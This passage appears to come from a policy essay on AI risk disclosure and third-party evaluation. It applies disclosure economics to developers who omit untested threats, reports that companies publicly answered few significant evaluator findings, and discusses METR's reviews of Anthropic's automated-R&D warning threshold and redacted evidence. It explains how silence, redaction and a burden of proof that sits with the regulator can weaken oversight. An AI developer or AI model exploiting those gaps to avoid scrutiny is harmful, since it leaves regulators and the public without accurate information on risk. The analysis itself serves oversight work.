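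AI developers couldn't simply adopt these figures, because reactor analysts have decades of records on how often pumps and valves fail, and no comparable records exist for most excluded AI threats. Developers can still adopt the rule that the operator has to show an omission is unimportant, rather than the regulator having to show it is dangerous.

### Whether candour costs more than silence

Suppose developer A reports a 0.5 percent risk from the covered threats and adds that nobody tested for a threat that might add another 3 percent. Developer B ran the same tests and has the same gap but reports only the 0.5 percent, so a hurried buyer will choose B.

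Something like this happened to Anthropic after it disclosed that its filters had not covered the contractors' platforms. The Next Web put the filters in its headline and called the matter more serious than anything else in the risk report, including the raised misalignment rating that most other outlets had led with. A developer with the same fault would have avoided that headline by not publishing a risk report.

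Mowshowitz reacted differently. He had been sceptical of such reports but changed his mind. On the assumption that Anthropic was not silently leaving out the worst, he came away moderately more positive, because he had expected mistakes at least as bad and had not expected the company to disclose them all. His reaction depends on his prior assumption that every developer has faults of this kind.

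The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 what would follow if everybody drew conclusions from silence. Suppose four developers have excluded risks of 1, 2, 3 and 4 percent. Each knows its own figure and can prove it at no cost, and none can lie. If all four stay silent, readers assume the average, 2.5 percent. The developers at 1 and 2 percent would look better if they published, so they do. Readers now know that the silent ones average 3.5 percent, so the developer at 3 percent publishes too. Only the developer at 4 percent is left, and readers can work out its figure from its silence. On this argument, nobody needs to force developers to disclose, because sensible readers treat silence as the worst possible news.

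Real disclosure differs from this in several ways. One is that the developer may not know its own figure, a case that Ronald Dye analysed in 1985. Suppose half of all developers have never looked, and readers can't tell them from those that looked and kept quiet. Developers that know their figure is 1 or 2 percent still publish. But the silent group now includes many that don't know their figure, so readers estimate the group's average at about 2.8 percent, and developers at 3 and 4 percent do better by staying silent. Anthropic did not notice its own gap for eleven months, so this kind of ignorance is evidently common enough that a developer that knows its figure can pass as one that doesn't.

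Disclosure may also help attackers or competitors, which gives a developer a legitimate reason to stay silent. And readers may be less suspicious of silence than the theory requires. In an experiment published by Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin in 2021, one player saw a secret number and could either reveal it truthfully or say nothing. The higher the second player guessed, the better the first player did. When the first player said nothing, the second guessed too high on average, so the first benefited from staying silent.

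Lists of threats pose a further difficulty of their own, because readers can treat an omission as bad news only if they notice it. A used-car buyer will be suspicious of a seller who doesn't mention the mileage, but few buyers of a chatbot would think to ask about contractors' platforms. A standard form helps because the entry "Threats excluded: none stated" makes the omission obvious. It can't help with a threat that neither the developer nor the form's designers have thought of.

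Regulators and large customers could change the incentives by requiring the same form from everyone and scoring a blank field as the worst plausible answer. Developer B would then have to disclose its gap or be scored as if the gap were larger.

### What companies do with outside findings

The value of a second evaluation depends on *a*, the chance that the developer acts on a correct alarm. Stephen Casper and three colleagues at Harvard looked for public evidence of this. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Belfer Center, November 2026) draws on 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026.

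| | Number |
|---|---|
| Distinct findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings that might pose a credible safety hazard | 211 |
| Of the 211, findings that met the criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Of the 179, findings with no specific and proportionate public response from the company | 154 (86%) |
| Of the 211, findings that policymakers took up | 40 |
| Cases in which they took binding action | 1 |

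The study counted a response only if the company had publicly documented a particular mitigation, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. If a company fixed a fault quietly, on its lawyers' advice or because its own staff had also found it, the study would record no response. So outsiders can see that companies responded properly to 14 percent of significant findings, but the true share is probably higher.

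If a were 14 percent, testing the excluded threat in the opening example would lower its 3 percent only to about 2.7 percent. An approver who wants the full benefit of a second evaluation should therefore get the developer to commit in writing, before the test, to what it will do after an alarm. The study recommends something similar. It compares AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concludes that formal mechanisms for remediation, verification and follow-up could make companies respond more consistently.

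Anthropic's response to criticism of its February 2026 case about automated research was visible but modest. METR, which had criticised the case, expected Anthropic to revise the public version along lines the two had discussed, and promised to publish a further review if the changes affected its opinion. METR's updated review covers the anticipated changes but does not withdraw its main criticism. The criticism led to a plan to improve the document, which is different from changing what Anthropic released or when.

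### Low risk, and a warning threshold plausibly crossed

METR returned to the same subject in the autumn with much more access. Anthropic shared the private version of its August Risk Report and extensive other data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models covered, those of 15 July, was low. METR also thinks these models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

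These findings are compatible. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the threshold has two parts. Anthropic must observe or expect its models' capabilities improving at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and the speed-up must plausibly come from AI automating that research. A company can meet both conditions while its current models are still unlikely to cause a catastrophe, because an early warning has to come before the risk is high to be useful.

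Anthropic's public report in August described the speed-up from AI as significant but short of a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was a factor just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the company's overall speed-up exceeded two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

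With an estimate of 1.97 and a threshold of 2, the true value is almost as likely to be above the threshold as below it. If the error were symmetrical with a standard deviation of 0.3 (an invented figure), the chance of exceeding the threshold would be about 46 percent, or somewhat less if Anthropic was right about the direction of the error. Someone who read only the public sentence might have thought that chance was near zero.

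Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only its public version, thinks Anthropic has now crossed the threshold. She relies on METR's finding that capabilities improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before. The policy uses a slightly different comparison. The true acceleration is larger than this figure if AI was already speeding up research in the earlier year, and smaller if some earlier period was faster still.

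Outsiders can't settle this from the published evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could accelerate other developers. METR lists what it could and could not discuss, and adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. In auditing terms, METR was entitled to give an opinion because the restriction limited what readers could see, not what the auditor could see, but readers have to decide how far to trust that opinion.

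In a case like this, the wording an approver chooses for a release's trigger determines whether an estimate of 1.97 starts a review. It does if the developer must act unless it can show that it has not crossed the threshold. If the developer must act only once somebody has shown that it crossed the threshold, it can carry on for as long as the uncertainty lasts.
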